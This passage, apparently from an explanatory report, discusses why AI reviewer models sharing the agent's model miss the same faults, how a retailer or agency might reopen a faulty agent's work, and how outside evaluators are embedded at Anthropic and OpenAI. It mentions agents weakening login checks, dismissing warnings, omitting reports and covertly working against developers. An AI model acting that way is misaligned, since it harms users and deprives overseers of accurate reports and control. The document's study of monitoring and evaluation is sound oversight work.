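That omission matters because a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent can miss the same faults. At 200 changes a day, the retailer's agent makes 50,000 in a working year. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 contains a serious fault, for a total of 50. A reviewer that misses 10% of them at random lets five through. If the reviewer instead runs on the agent's model and cannot detect half the faults, for the same reason that the agent made them, it lets through those 25 plus 10% of the rest, or 27 to 28 in all. If five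 such reviewers all had to approve each change, they would catch nearly all of the other faults, but the same 25 would still get through.

These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has established how many blind spots two copies of a model share in practice. A reviewer model from another developer should share fewer, but models learn from much of the same text, and one planted instruction might redirect both. Ordinary software tests and human readers miss faults for different reasons than models do, so they are worth keeping even if a second model finds more faults.

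The inquiry into OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence about AI reviewers. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt had six days at the company, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had too much material to review themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than human researchers', and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This was one hurried inquiry, but the three reviewers were specialists who knew what to look for, and a retailer's approvers would probably do worse.

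### Reopening the agent's work

Suppose the retailer discovers that an update 60 days ago made its agent occasionally weaken login checks. The supplier can correct the model in an afternoon, but the retailer still has 12,000 changes to assess. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person a full working year. Restoring the website to its state 60 days ago would be quicker, but it would also remove every good repair since then, including security fixes.

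The retailer would do better to start with changes to logins, payments and logs, and with changes that no person had read. To do this, it needs a record of which version of the model made each change. It should also reopen the bug reports that the agent dismissed as harmless. These are easy to forget because they produced no new code, but an agent could do as much harm by ignoring an important warning as by writing a bad change.

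An agency also needs to review intelligence reports that a faulty agent shaped, and Graves points out that a supplier can't do this for it. The task resembles the CIA's review, after Ames's arrest, of reports from Soviet sources. It is harder in one respect, because a summary can mislead by leaving out a report that the analyst never knew existed. The agency could keep the agent's source material and have someone else summarise a sample of it, which would reveal at least the recurring omissions.

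### Outside evaluators inside the AI companies

The retailer has to rely on the developer for most of what it knows about the model, and until recently few outsiders scrutinized the developer. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators could watch models in training, speak to staff and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. It also says there are no standards yet for their access, reporting or funding.

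The right to publish was disputed from the start. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six evaluators have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories,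 and METR may object publicly without revealing what it had to remove. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. This compartmentation protects Anthropic's secrets but sacrifices some expertise.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also pays Accenture for its work but says pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

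Two METR reports from November show how much redaction can matter. They came from an earlier project in which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and said the company's public report understated how fast AI was accelerating its work. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

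Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that withholding details made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details would have helped other developers go faster. That is a real danger, but withholding them also suits a company with competitors. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic is a good reason to trust it, though it needs Anthropic's permission to return.

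OpenAI's scheme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms for the four participating organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
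| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

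Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A researcher told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Thezvi welcomes the work but says the access is nothing like an employee's, and that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The published terms support that criticism.

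Even excellent reports would only partly help the retailer, because they can show that a model tends to hide mistakes but not what it will do with the retailer's permissions and code.

Evaluators are also insiders. They learn secrets that rival companies and foreign services would like to have, and they may later work for a competitor. According to The Indian Express, the companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two developers at once. The evaluator METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.
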